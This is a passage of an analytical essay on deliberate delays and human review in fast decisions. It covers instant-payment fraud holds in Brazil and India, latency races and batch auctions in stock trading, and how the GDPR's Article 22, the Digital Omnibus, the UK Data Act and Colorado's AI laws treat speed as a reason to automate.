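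The central bank later let customers start the night period at 10 p.m. instead of 8 p.m., as Mercado & Consumo reported in November 2021. By the end of 2022, under Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa nº 331* (2022), banks had to set limits for each period of the day. ABCD Jornal's *Limite de transação deixa de existir e horário noturno é flexibilizado* explains that banks took 24 to 48 hours to grant a customer's request for a higher limit but had to lower a limit at once. Without that delay, a kidnapper could make the victim raise the limit first and then pay.

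The European regulation instead gives customers the right to set their own ceiling on instant transfers and to change it at any time before placing an order. This is convenient for Anna, but a fraudster on the phone can talk her into raising the ceiling and sending the money in the same call.

Since November 2024, Brazil has also restricted payments from phones and computers that aren't registered with the customer's bank. Customers using such a device can send at most R$200 per transfer and R$1,000 a day, according to TV Guararapes' *Banco Central faz ajustes para aperfeiçoar segurança do Pix*. The rule targets thieves who have someone's password but not their phone. The effect of the original night limit would be hard to measure, because Pix was less than a year old and growing quickly when the limit began, and the central bank introduced the return procedure a month later.

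### India's one-hour delay

In April 2026 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, proposed a delay for a much larger group of payments. The payer's bank would hold any transfer of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more for an hour if it came from an individual or small firm, and the payer could cancel it during that time for any reason. If the payment looked suspicious, the bank would explain why and ask the payer to confirm it, but the final decision would be the payer's. Payments to merchants and recurring payments would be exempt.

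The central bank based the ₹10,000 threshold on official crime reports. Transfers above that amount made up about 45% of reported frauds but 98.5% of the money lost, so the delay would miss more than half of the frauds but cover nearly all of the losses. The bank also wanted to let customers exempt an urgent payment or a trusted recipient, but it recognized that a fraudster could persuade a victim to use the exemption.

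The paper gives these totals for digital payment fraud:

| Year | Reported frauds | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | ₹5.5 billion |
| 2022 | 690,000 | ₹22.9 billion |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | ₹74.7 billion |
| 2024 | 2,400,000 | ₹228.5 billion |
| 2025 | 2,800,000 | ₹229.3 billion |

The value tripled in 2024 and then barely changed in 2025, even though India had not introduced the one-hour delay. If India had introduced it on January 1, 2025, many people would have credited the delay with stopping the increase. A country that wants to know whether a delay works would do better to introduce it first at some banks, or above some amounts.

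By November 23, 2026, the central bank had dropped the idea of a one-hour delay, Panda (2026) reported in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. Its new draft rules would instead give customers a switch that blocks all new outgoing payments. Customers could also name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount they choose. That person would see the amount and recipient and have one hour to approve the transfer. The bank would reject it if no answer came. The rules would take effect on July 1, 2027, if the central bank adopts them, according to Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* (2026).

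A trusted person is a promising reviewer because the fraudster has not been talking to her. The April paper would have made this protection compulsory for people over 70 and people with disabilities, but the November draft makes it voluntary for everyone, so the people most at risk may never sign up. The draft also excludes payments through UPI, the system that handles most of India's digital payments.

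India already imposes a shorter list of waits. Under rules dated November 5, 2026, payment firms other than banks must block online payments for at least 12 hours after a customer changes her phone number or email address. NDTV Profit's *RBI Consolidates Cybersecurity Rules, Prescribes New Safeguards For Non-Bank Payment Firms* (2026) presented this wait as new, but Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026) says the central bank kept it from earlier rules. Few honest customers need to pay someone the same morning they change their number, so this kind of wait causes little inconvenience.

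### Nine honest customers for each fraud

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how many honest people it affects. In an example with invented numbers, a bank handles a million transfers and holds 1 in 1,000 of them for a day. If 1 in 10 of the held payments is fraudulent, the bank delays 100 fraudulent payments and 900 honest ones, or nine honest payments for each fraudulent one.

That is the best case, in which every held fraud is also a stopped fraud. If p is the share of held payments that are fraudulent and s is the share of those that the bank manages to stop, the number of honest customers delayed for each fraud stopped is

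(1 − p) / (p × s)

If half the victims insist on paying, s is 0.5 and the number rises from 9 to 18.

Suppose also that the million transfers include 200 frauds, so the software misses 100 of them, and that each fraud costs the victim €2,000. Calling about a held payment costs the bank €10. The alternative is to delay every transfer by a day without calling anyone. We generously assume that the wait alone changes the minds of half the victims.

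| | Hold 1 in 1,000 and phone the customer | Delay every transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments delayed | 900 | 999,800 |
| Frauds stopped | 50 | 100 |
| Honest payments delayed per fraud stopped | 18 | 9,998 |
| Losses prevented, minus the cost of calls | €90,000 | €200,000 |
| The same, per honest payment delayed | €100 | €0.20 |

Delaying every payment stops twice as many frauds as the selective hold, but it is worth doing only if a day's wait costs the average honest customer less than 20 cents. The selective hold is worth doing even if the wait costs up to €100. Most people would put the cost of a day's wait somewhere between those two figures.

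The result depends heavily on how often the software flags honest payments, because they far outnumber frauds. Here it flags only 0.09% of them. If it flagged 1% of them and the same 100 frauds, the bank would delay about 10,000 honest customers, or 200 for each fraud stopped, and the phone calls would cost slightly more than the €100,000 they saved.

An average also hides large differences between customers. Someone sending a birthday present loses almost nothing by waiting, but someone paying a deposit on a flat could lose the flat, and British law would not make the bank compensate them. A bank can reduce such losses by calling customers with the most urgent payments first and releasing each legitimate payment straight after the call. The €10 call might then shorten the delay from a day to half an hour.

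## Stock trading: a deadline made by rivals

High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell very quickly. Each has to act before its rivals, so whenever one gets faster, the others have less time. Their time limit is therefore not fixed, unlike the ten seconds for a European bank transfer.

### How a latency race works

Most stock exchanges keep a running list of offers to buy and sell. Many offers come from market makers, trading firms that post a buying price and a slightly higher selling price and earn the difference, called the spread. Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is worth $100.00 a share, and a market maker offers to sell at $100.01. Futures on the index then jump in Chicago, and every firm watching them knows the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its offer, while its rivals send messages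 to buy at $100.01.

The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's message arrives first, that firm makes four cents a share at the market maker's expense, and the other firms get nothing. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between a signal and the response. Budish (2023) explains in *Viewpoint* that when N equally fast firms race, the market maker is too late with probability (N − 1)/N. With five firms, that is 80%, even though all five saw the same public news at the same moment.

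Only a firm's speed relative to its rivals matters, so if every message took a second longer, the same firm would still win the same four cents. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, and according to Budish, faster links soon made it obsolete. The speed of light limits how early anyone in New York can react to events in Chicago, but it doesn't create a physical deadline, because no harm follows if everyone reacts later.

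### The case for batch auctions

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the exchanges' rules for the race for speed. When an exchange trades continuously and processes messages one at a time, one firm's message always arrives first, so that firm profits even from news that everyone sees at once.

A simplified version of their model shows who pays for it. Let h be half the spread, which is what an investor pays a market maker on each share. Investors trade I shares a minute, and news moves the price K times a minute. Sniping an out-of-date offer earns an average of G. A firm that only snipes wins one race in N, so it makes KG/N a minute. A market maker earns Ih from investors and loses KG(N − 1)/N to snipers. Firms can choose either role, so in equilibrium both must pay the same:

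Ih − KG(N − 1)/N = KG/N

which simplifies to

Ih = KG

N has dropped out of the equation, so investors pay for the whole prize through the spread, however many firms are racing. In the example, h is one cent and a sniper gains four cents, which fits the equation if investors trade four shares for every jump in the price. If new firms can join the race freely, they keep joining until total spending on speed equals the prize, so investors end up paying for the cables.

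Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval, find the price at which supply meets demand, and carry out all the trades at that price. The market maker in the example would usually have time to withdraw its offer. If it didn't withdraw in time, several rivals would want its shares and would bid the price up towards $100.05, so the market maker would receive most of the four cents.

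The fastest firm would still have an advantage when news came so late in an interval that only it could respond before the auction. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, a lead of 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) would matter for 0.01% of news, and Spread Networks' three-millisecond lead would matter for 3%.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data record trades and offers but not failed attempts, so researchers can't tell from them whether traders raced to make a particular trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified races using a complete set of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the error messages that losers receive. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the messages. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between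 August and October 2015 and cover shares in 350 of the largest listed British companies.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or withdraw the same offer, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average margin was 79 microseconds. A person who needs a quarter of a second to press a button takes about 3,000 times as long as that average margin. For a typical large company, the races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of all races. In about 4% of races,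 the message that arrived later won because the exchange's equipment happened to process it first.

The average race was worth only about £2. The totals depend on how strictly one defines a race:

| All 350 companies, unless stated | Main estimate | Range under other definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading volume in races | 21% | 10% to 44% |
| Fall in the cost of trading if races ended | 17% | 7% to 42% |
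| Yearly profit from races, all UK share trading | about £60 million | about £30 million to £100 million |
| Yearly profit from races, worldwide share trading | about $5 billion | $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion |

The cost is about 42p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues accept that ordinary households needn't worry about this when they save, though it adds up for large investors. The worldwide figure is the least certain, because it applies the rate found in London in 2015 to exchanges with different rules. Budish co-wrote both the auction proposal and this study, and he and his co-authors hope others will repeat the measurement elsewhere.

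### A delay of 350 microseconds

IEX, an American exchange, adopted a smaller change than batch auctions. In *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, Bollerman, one of its founders, describes a coil of fibre-optic cable that slows access to the exchange by 350 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time it takes to blink.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, point out that IEX exempts price changes to "pegged" orders, which automatically follow the market price, from the coil's delay. When prices move on another exchange, IEX can update these orders while a sniper's message is still in the coil. If the coil delayed everything equally, the same firm would still win each race, 350 microseconds later. In a laboratory experiment by Khapko and Zoican, which Aramian and Comerton-Forde review, participants spent 20% less on speed when a delay let traders withdraw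 their offers without waiting, but a delay for everyone made no difference.

IEX's application to become a full exchange met fierce opposition. NYSE, which runs the New York Stock Exchange, called it "unfair, complex and opaque", according to CFA Institute's *IEX Exchange Application* (2015). IEX replied that it was responding to complexity NYSE and others had created for high-speed traders. Other opponents warned that the delay would make quoted prices stale and break rules on immediate access to orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, approved the application in June 2016. It considered a delay of under a millisecond too small to prevent fair access to prices, and promised a study within two years, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Newest stock exchange looks to slow down high-speed traders*. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond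 Speed Bump for NYSE American* reported that NYSE later proposed a 350-microsecond delay for one of its exchanges.

Evaluations of IEX have been fairly favourable. It introduced exchange trading in stages, in alphabetical order of stock symbols. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) compared stocks that had switched with those that had not yet done so, and found that trading costs fell on average. But IEX was also becoming a full exchange at the same time, so the delay may not explain the whole fall. Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that delays generally narrow spreads on the exchange that adopts them, but that the effect on the whole market is still unclear. IEX had only about 2% of American trading, and other exchanges changed their fees or rules along with their speed.

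Breakdowns in the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which only a few firms can use, provide better evidence that the race itself is costly. Shkilko and Sokolov found that spreads narrowed when the links failed, according to Aramian and Comerton-Forde.

Defenders of fast trading reply that high-frequency firms also act as market makers, and that competition among them has often narrowed spreads. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has made markets cheaper overall, but argue that batch auctions would keep the useful algorithms and remove only the reward for being slightly faster. Another worry is that prices would reflect news more slowly, though a tenth of a second matters very little to an investor who plans to hold shares for ten years, and companies publish their earnings only four times a year.

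The practical objections are harder to answer. If each exchange adopted its own kind of delay, brokers would find it harder to get their customers the best price. An exchange that slows down alone may also lose the fast traders, who bring it a lot of business. In 2016 Aquis, a European exchange, went further than IEX and barred firms trading with their own money from taking posted offers. One study found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and that other exchanges did not suffer. Aquis later lifted the ban, saying it had eventually reduced trading opportunities and made orders take longer to complete. Some European exchanges hold auctions during the day, but their design differs from the one Budish and colleagues proposed, and they have attracted little trading. These examples show that slower trading struggles to attract business when continuous trading is available elsewhere, but not how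 well auctions would work if every exchange held them.

### Two lenders and a day's review

Lenders can face the same difficulty. Suppose lenders A and B each choose whether to spend a day reviewing doubtful applications or to decide them at once. The payoffs are invented yearly profits in millions of euros, with A's first:

| | B reviews for a day | B decides at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews for a day** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
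| **A decides at once** | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

If both review, they share the customers and have fewer defaults. If only A decides at once, it wins enough customers from B to outweigh its extra defaults. If both decide at once, neither gains customers from the other, and both have the extra defaults.

If B reviews, A earns 12 by deciding at once and 10 by reviewing. If B decides at once, A earns 7 by doing the same and 4 by reviewing. A therefore does better without review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 7, although each would earn 10 if both reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A manager at A who believes in human review can't restore it alone without cutting A's profit from 7 to 4.

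A rule for both lenders can change this. If a regulator fined each lender more than €3 million a year for skipping review, each would earn more by reviewing, whatever the other did. A fine of €2.5 million would work only if each lender expected the other to review. Against a rival that reviews, a lender would earn €9.5 million by deciding at once and €10 million by reviewing. If the rival decided at once, however, the lender would earn €4.5 million by doing the same and only €4 million by reviewing. The rule also has to cover everyone who competes for these borrowers, or an exempt lender will take the customers that A and B lose.

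The two lenders might also keep review without a rule. If A drops review this year and B follows next year, A gains 2 once and then loses 3 every year after that. A would accept that only if it valued next year's profit at less than 40% of this year's. But cooperation is harder among twenty lenders, and an explicit agreement among competitors to serve customers more slowly could break competition law.

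The example also shows the limits of the test suggested for the furniture shop, making some doubtful applicants wait and counting how many leave. A lender that tries this when every rival is fast learns that review would cost it 3, the difference between 7 and 4, but not that it would gain 3 if everyone reviewed. A regulator could find out by trying a common waiting period in one region first.

This dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs. If reviewers only repeat the computer's score, both lenders may earn more without them, and there is no dilemma. The table also leaves out the borrowers. Moving from review to instant decisions lowers the two lenders' combined payoff from 20 to 14. If borrowers gain more than 6 from quick answers, after subtracting what they lose without review, the race makes people better off overall and a rule against it would do harm. If they gain only 2, that offsets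 part of the lenders' loss, but the race is still wasteful.

Share traders gain almost nothing when all of them become three milliseconds faster. A borrower with a broken boiler, or a policyholder whose bicycle has been stolen, may benefit from an answer today even if every firm is equally fast. A delay shared by all firms therefore harms these customers in a way that it doesn't harm traders.

Batch auctions may offer some of the same benefit for loans without making borrowers wait a day. A comparison website could collect lenders' offers for an hour and show them to the borrower together. A lender that spent 50 minutes on an application would then be at no disadvantage to one that answered in a second, and the two would have to compete on the interest rate.

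## Whether the law accepts speed as a reason: Europe and Colorado

A rule that binds every competitor can remove the pressure to drop human review. The European Union has had such a rule since May 2018, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions but makes an exception for those "necessary" for a contract. Since November 2025, EU lawmakers have been arguing about whether a firm can use that exception when a person could have made the decision.

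### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An instant approval can also fall under the rule, since it leaves the borrower with a debt.

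A firm may still leave such a decision to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into, or carrying out, a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable protections.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception to let software decide on its own must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards can all come after the decision, so if a lender's software refuses the armchair buyer at the checkout, no employee has to look at her case unless she asks.

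The regulation doesn't define "necessary", and the contract exception can be read in two ways. Regulators ask whether the automation is necessary. Read literally, though, the exception requires only the decision to be necessary. A lender must decide whether to lend before it can make a loan, so on the literal reading every credit decision qualifies, however the lender makes it. The exception would then cover nearly every decision that comes before a contract.

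### How regulators treat speed and large volumes

The national data protection authorities set out their interpretation of the law in guidelines known as WP251. They revised the guidelines in February 2018, and their successor body, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. WP251 acknowledges that firms automate decisions to make them faster, more efficient and more consistent, but says these benefits alone are "not always sufficient" to show that the processing is necessary for a contract. Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists.

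"Not always" allows for exceptions, and the guidelines give an example involving large volumes. A popular employer advertises a job and receives tens of thousands of applications. It may find that it can't practically identify suitable candidates without first using software to discard irrelevant applications. Under the guidelines, automation may then be necessary.

Yet people could read those 20,000 applications. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a month's work for ten temporary staff. The guidelines' description of this as impractical is a judgment about how much an employer should have to spend to fill one post. A lender with half a million applications could make the same argument, but it could also pay reviewers with some of the money it earns from half a million customers.

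The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has been stricter about a similar phrase in a GDPR provision that lets firms use personal data when a contract requires it. In a case between Meta and the German competition authority in July 2023, the Court held that using the data must be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the contract. The firm has to show that the main subject of the contract could not be achieved without it. It isn't enough that using the data is helpful or that the contract mentions it. In January 2025 the Court applied this test to a French railway company that required customers to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". The company wanted to address them politely, but it could have used a neutral greeting.

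Neither case was about Article 22, and the Court could read the same word differently there. But if it applied the same test, a lender would struggle to show that it could not offer a one-month loan without answering in one second.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates credit scores for lenders, which then decide whether to lend. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase data that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

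In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that had referred the case said a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was concerned that counting only the lender's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score that the lender could not explain, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no obligations to her under Article 22.

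The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition. People don't have to object before it protects them, so the firm needs an exception from the start.

The judgment makes it harder to avoid the rule by adding an employee at the end of the process. WP251 already required the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A loan officer who signs whatever the score indicates does little more than Cigna's doctors did. But "draws strongly" is a matter of degree, and a bank that rejects half of its low scorers and lends to the rest after a phone call can reasonably argue that the score did not determine the outcome.

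The Court did not decide whether speed can make automation necessary. It left the German court to examine whether a national law on credit scoring gave SCHUFA a valid exception, and expressed doubts about that law. After the ruling, more of what scoring firms and lenders do needed an exception, so they had more reason to want a broad reading of the contract exception.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that it presented as simplifying the EU's digital laws. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. It would also make the contract exception apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

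European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected to both changes in *Beyond Simplification*. It argued that starting with a permission would make automation look normal, whereas the GDPR treats it as a risk that needs justifying. Its main objection to the second change was that it is circular, since a firm could build a service around automated decisions and then call automation necessary because the service depends on it. The law would no longer distinguish what a contract objectively requires from what suits the way the firm is organised. EDRi expected employers, lenders and insurers to argue that their scale requires automation even where they could involve people, which would leave individuals to challenge decisions afterwards.

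EDRi also maintained that the current test has consistently been strict and requires automation to be indispensable, not just efficient or cheap. That fairly describes the Court's approach to contracts in general, but the regulators' own guidelines already allow some of the flexibility that worries EDRi, as the job example in WP251 shows.

Supporters of the change can point to that inconsistency. A person could in principle make almost any decision that software makes about a loan or a job. If that always ruled out automation, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, and lawmakers presumably meant it to have some effect. Firms also can't easily tell in advance how many applications a regulator will consider enough to justify automation. The Commission's wording would settle the matter, and the package's stated reason for the change is greater legal certainty.

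A compromise would be to count a human alternative only if it is workable and about as effective as software. People would then disagree about what "effective" means. A person who takes a day may do at least as well as software if it means reaching a sound decision, but software will always win if it includes answering within a second. Including speed would again let the firm set the standard by which the law judges it.

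### From February to October 2026

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, where the country holding the rotating presidency drafts compromises. The Council's first draft on data protection, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated February 20. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the draft deleted the changes to Article 22, along with recital 38, the preamble paragraph that explained them. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the subject.

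The presidency reopened the issue within two months. In an explanatory note of April 17, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it said the new draft preserved Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had demanded. But the draft brought back recital 38, which explains that automation can be necessary for a contract even when the decision could be made another way. The presidency said it had also considered the joint opinion of the EU's two data protection authorities in drafting the text, though it did not credit them with the solution for Article 22.

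Moving the change from the article to a recital in the preamble weakened it. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law but does not let them override its articles, so it could still read "necessary" strictly. The clarification would also be easy to miss. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, which analyses a different part of the package, points out that a recital in the amending law won't appear in the consolidated text of the GDPR. A loan applicant who looked up Article 22 would find the old wording of the contract exception.

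Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that in May the presidency added to the recital a reminder that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions. In the fifth draft, from June (Council of the EU, 2026), recital 38 states that a firm may use solely automated processing even when a person could also make the decision. If several automated methods are equally effective, the firm should choose the less intrusive one.

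That last sentence preserves a comparison only between automated methods. A lender might have to choose a scoring model that uses bank records over one that also reads a customer's browsing history, but it would not have to compare either model with a human underwriter. The GDPR's drafters were concerned both about how much data firms collect and about people being judged without anyone considering their circumstances. This comparison addresses only the first concern.

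Governments were negotiating without an official impact assessment. In a note of June 11, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency acknowledged that this had made the work harder, especially on the definition of personal data and on cookies. The note's list of 17 ways the draft would simplify data protection does not include the clarification about automated decisions. That fits the presidency's view that the clarification only explains existing law. It also suggests that governments paid little attention to a sentence that could affect millions of credit applications.

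The Council had expected to agree on its position at the end of June. It took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from AAVIT, a Czech technology association that welcomed the delay. Ireland took over the presidency in July, circulated new texts on September 3 and October 2, and secured an agreement on October 21, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

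SCL, a British association for technology law, has summarised the agreed position. Its summary covers research, cookies, biometric data and data breach reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The June wording of recital 38 therefore indicates what governments want, but does not prove what they approved in October.

The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before talks on the final text can begin. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report, which largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). After the October agreement, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that Parliament had still not adopted a position. It cited noyb, a privacy group campaigning against the package,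 as saying that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the current ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. So Parliament may well resist the Council's reading of necessity, but its vote is hard to predict.

### Does a wish for an instant answer make speed part of the contract?

Lenders could answer the charge of circularity by arguing that customers want an immediate decision, so the product is specifically a loan in seconds, which only software can supply. If this argument succeeds, speed is part of the contract because customers want it, not because of how the firm has organised itself.

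Under the Court's ruling against Meta, mentioning a type of processing in a contract doesn't make it necessary, so a lender can't establish necessity just by writing "decision within ten seconds" into its terms. It has to show that the main subject of the contract would fail without automation. The armchair buyer wants €300 of credit for a month and a chair that will arrive in a few weeks, and she can have both even if the lender answers tomorrow.

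The reply is better when a service loses its value quickly. Suppose someone finds a shared car on the street at 1 a.m. and wants to drive home. Approval at nine in the morning would be useless to her. Speed is part of what she is buying, whether or not the company advertises it. This suggests testing whether the customer would still get substantially what she came for if the answer took a day, which doesn't depend on how a firm arranges its own work.

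Under that test, even the car company could justify automating only some of its checks. It can check a customer's licence and driving record when she joins, days before her first trip, as European banks now check their customers against the sanctions list before any payment. Only the checks that depend on that night, such as whether someone else is using her account, would have to be automatic.

Many borrowers fall between these cases. A person whose boiler has broken may have good reason to want the money today, while someone else at the same checkout would happily wait. The lender can't tell them apart from the application, but it could offer a choice between an instant decision by software and a decision by an employee the next working day, and describe both plainly. A customer who then picks the instant decision can fairly be said to have chosen speed.

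The exception for explicit consent already covers that choice. Consent must be freely given, so the slower route would have to be a real alternative, offering the same loan at the same price without a week-long queue designed to put people off. The contract exception doesn't require lenders to offer an alternative. A looser necessity test would therefore benefit a lender because it could offer only the instant route, though it would never learn how many customers wanted speed and how many had no other option.

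The lender's argument applies less well to refusals. Customers who want a quick answer mostly want a quick yes, and few would prefer an immediate no to a yes tomorrow. The wording of the exception also fits refusals poorly, because a refusal can hardly be necessary for entering into a contract that it prevents. A lender can answer that it has to run the same assessment on everyone before it knows the result. That justifies assessing everyone by computer, but not turning a doubtful result into a final refusal instead of referring it to a person.

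The circularity objection is right about the Commission's wording but understates the problem. Under that wording, a lender could rely on the exception without designing its service around automation. It could refuse applicants by software even if it employed experienced underwriters with time to spare, because the exception would no longer depend on whether they could have done the work.

Circularity is more of a problem under the existing guidelines. An employer that replaces its application form with a single button may turn 2,000 applications into 40,000, and can then say that it has too many to read. WP251 doesn't address whether the firm caused the volume itself. Regulators could add that test without changing the GDPR, and an employer that had made applying so easy would then need to explain why it couldn't read the applications or ask applicants for a little more effort.

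### A person after the decision

Other recent laws put less weight on whether a firm may automate and more on what people can demand afterwards. In simplified form, they compare with Article 22 as follows:

| Law | What a firm must show before software decides | What the person can ask for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | That one of three exceptions applies | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the decision |
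| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | No separate reason for automating | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | For most data, only an ordinary legal ground for using it | Information, human intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the decision |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect | No separate reason for automating | Correction of wrong data, and an appeal with human review, subject to exceptions |
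| Colorado's 2026 replacement | No separate reason for automating | Correction of wrong data, and human review if commercially reasonable |

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since November 20, 2026, through the national laws that put it into effect. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many pay-later loans that earlier rules left out. Some shops that let customers pay later without interest or outside finance remain exempt, provided payment is due within 50 days of delivery, or 14 days for large online sellers.

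Under Article 18, a lender has to assess whether the borrower can repay, in her interest as well as its own. If the assessment involves automated processing, she has the right to human intervention. That right lets her get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, tell the lender her side, and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision on the loan. If the lender refuses the loan, it has to tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

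The word "involves" makes this right wider than the one in Article 22. A lender whose employee approves each refusal with a click might argue that its decisions aren't solely automated, but its assessment still involves automated processing. The borrower also doesn't have to show that the lender lacked a good reason to automate.

The directive therefore still allows an instant answer. The armchair buyer can learn at 3:00 p.m. that the lender has refused her, ask for a review at 3:05 and hear from an employee on Thursday. The directive itself sets no deadline for the review, so the review's value depends on how quickly the lender acts and whether the shop will still sell her the chair at the same price. As with a referral, the review is useful only if the employee gets information the software didn't have.

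Few refused applicants may ask for a review. If they ask as rarely as Cigna expected its patients to appeal, at 5%, only about two of the 39 good borrowers turned away in the earlier lending example will get one. European borrowers might ask more often, especially if the refusal notice includes a button for requesting a review. Referring doubtful applications to a person before refusing them would reach all of those willing to wait, even if they don't know their rights.

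The right is of even less use after a mistaken approval, because someone who has just received money she can't afford to repay is unlikely to demand that the lender reconsider. Article 18 addresses mistaken approvals by requiring lenders to assess affordability. It also prevents a lender from using its own poor assessment as grounds to cancel the loan later or change it to the borrower's disadvantage. A lender that approves quickly therefore bears the risk of a poor assessment, which gives it some reason to be careful, although high prices on the loans that are repaid can cover the losses from many errors.

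### Britain drops the necessity test for most data

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026. To make a solely automated decision with serious effects, a firm may now rely on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, except a new list of "recognised legitimate interests". It no longer has to show that a contract requires the decision, that a law authorises it or that the person has agreed.

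So a British lender that wants to answer in one second can rely on its legitimate interest in running an efficient business, without arguing that the contract requires speed. That ground has its own necessity test, and the lender has to weigh its interest against the applicant's. But the test applies to the use of data in general, and the law no longer presumes that deciding without a person is wrong.

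The older restrictions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A travel insurer can let software decide a claim for a stolen suitcase without meeting them. If it wants software to refuse a claim because of a customer's medical history, it will usually need her explicit consent, or a contract or legal requirement combined with a substantial public interest.

In return, the Act requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The firm has to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds should not count. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a later government could raise or lower that standard without a new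 Act.

EDRi fears that the Omnibus would turn a prohibition into a permission, and Britain has done that openly for ordinary data. The British approach avoids the circularity, since a firm doesn't have to call a convenient method necessary. Applicants can still complain that a review was poor, but they will find it difficult to challenge automation at the start by arguing that a person should have looked at their case first.

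### Colorado's exception for danger

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, dealt with urgency more directly. It covered important decisions in areas such as loans, insurance, jobs, housing and health care, which made it broader than the state laws that reserve medical refusals for clinicians. A person could appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The firm did not have to offer an appeal if doing so would not be in the consumer's best interest, including when delay might endanger her life or safety.

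That exception nearly distinguished physical deadlines from commercial ones. Like the Pentagon's exception for urgent attacks, it dealt with danger. A lender could not have used it to protect its checkout sales, because a refused borrower loses nothing when an employee reviews her application.

But the exception oddly applied to appeals, which come after the software has decided against someone. A patient whose emergency treatment the software has refused needs a fast appeal, and denying her one won't get her treated any sooner. The exception would make more sense for an adverse decision that must take effect immediately to protect the person, such as sending her to the nearest hospital instead of the one she asked for. Even then, she could go there first and appeal later.

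Courts will not have to settle this question, because the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. It first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 passed SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027. The new law appears to omit the exception for life and safety. It instead gives people who receive an adverse outcome a right to meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

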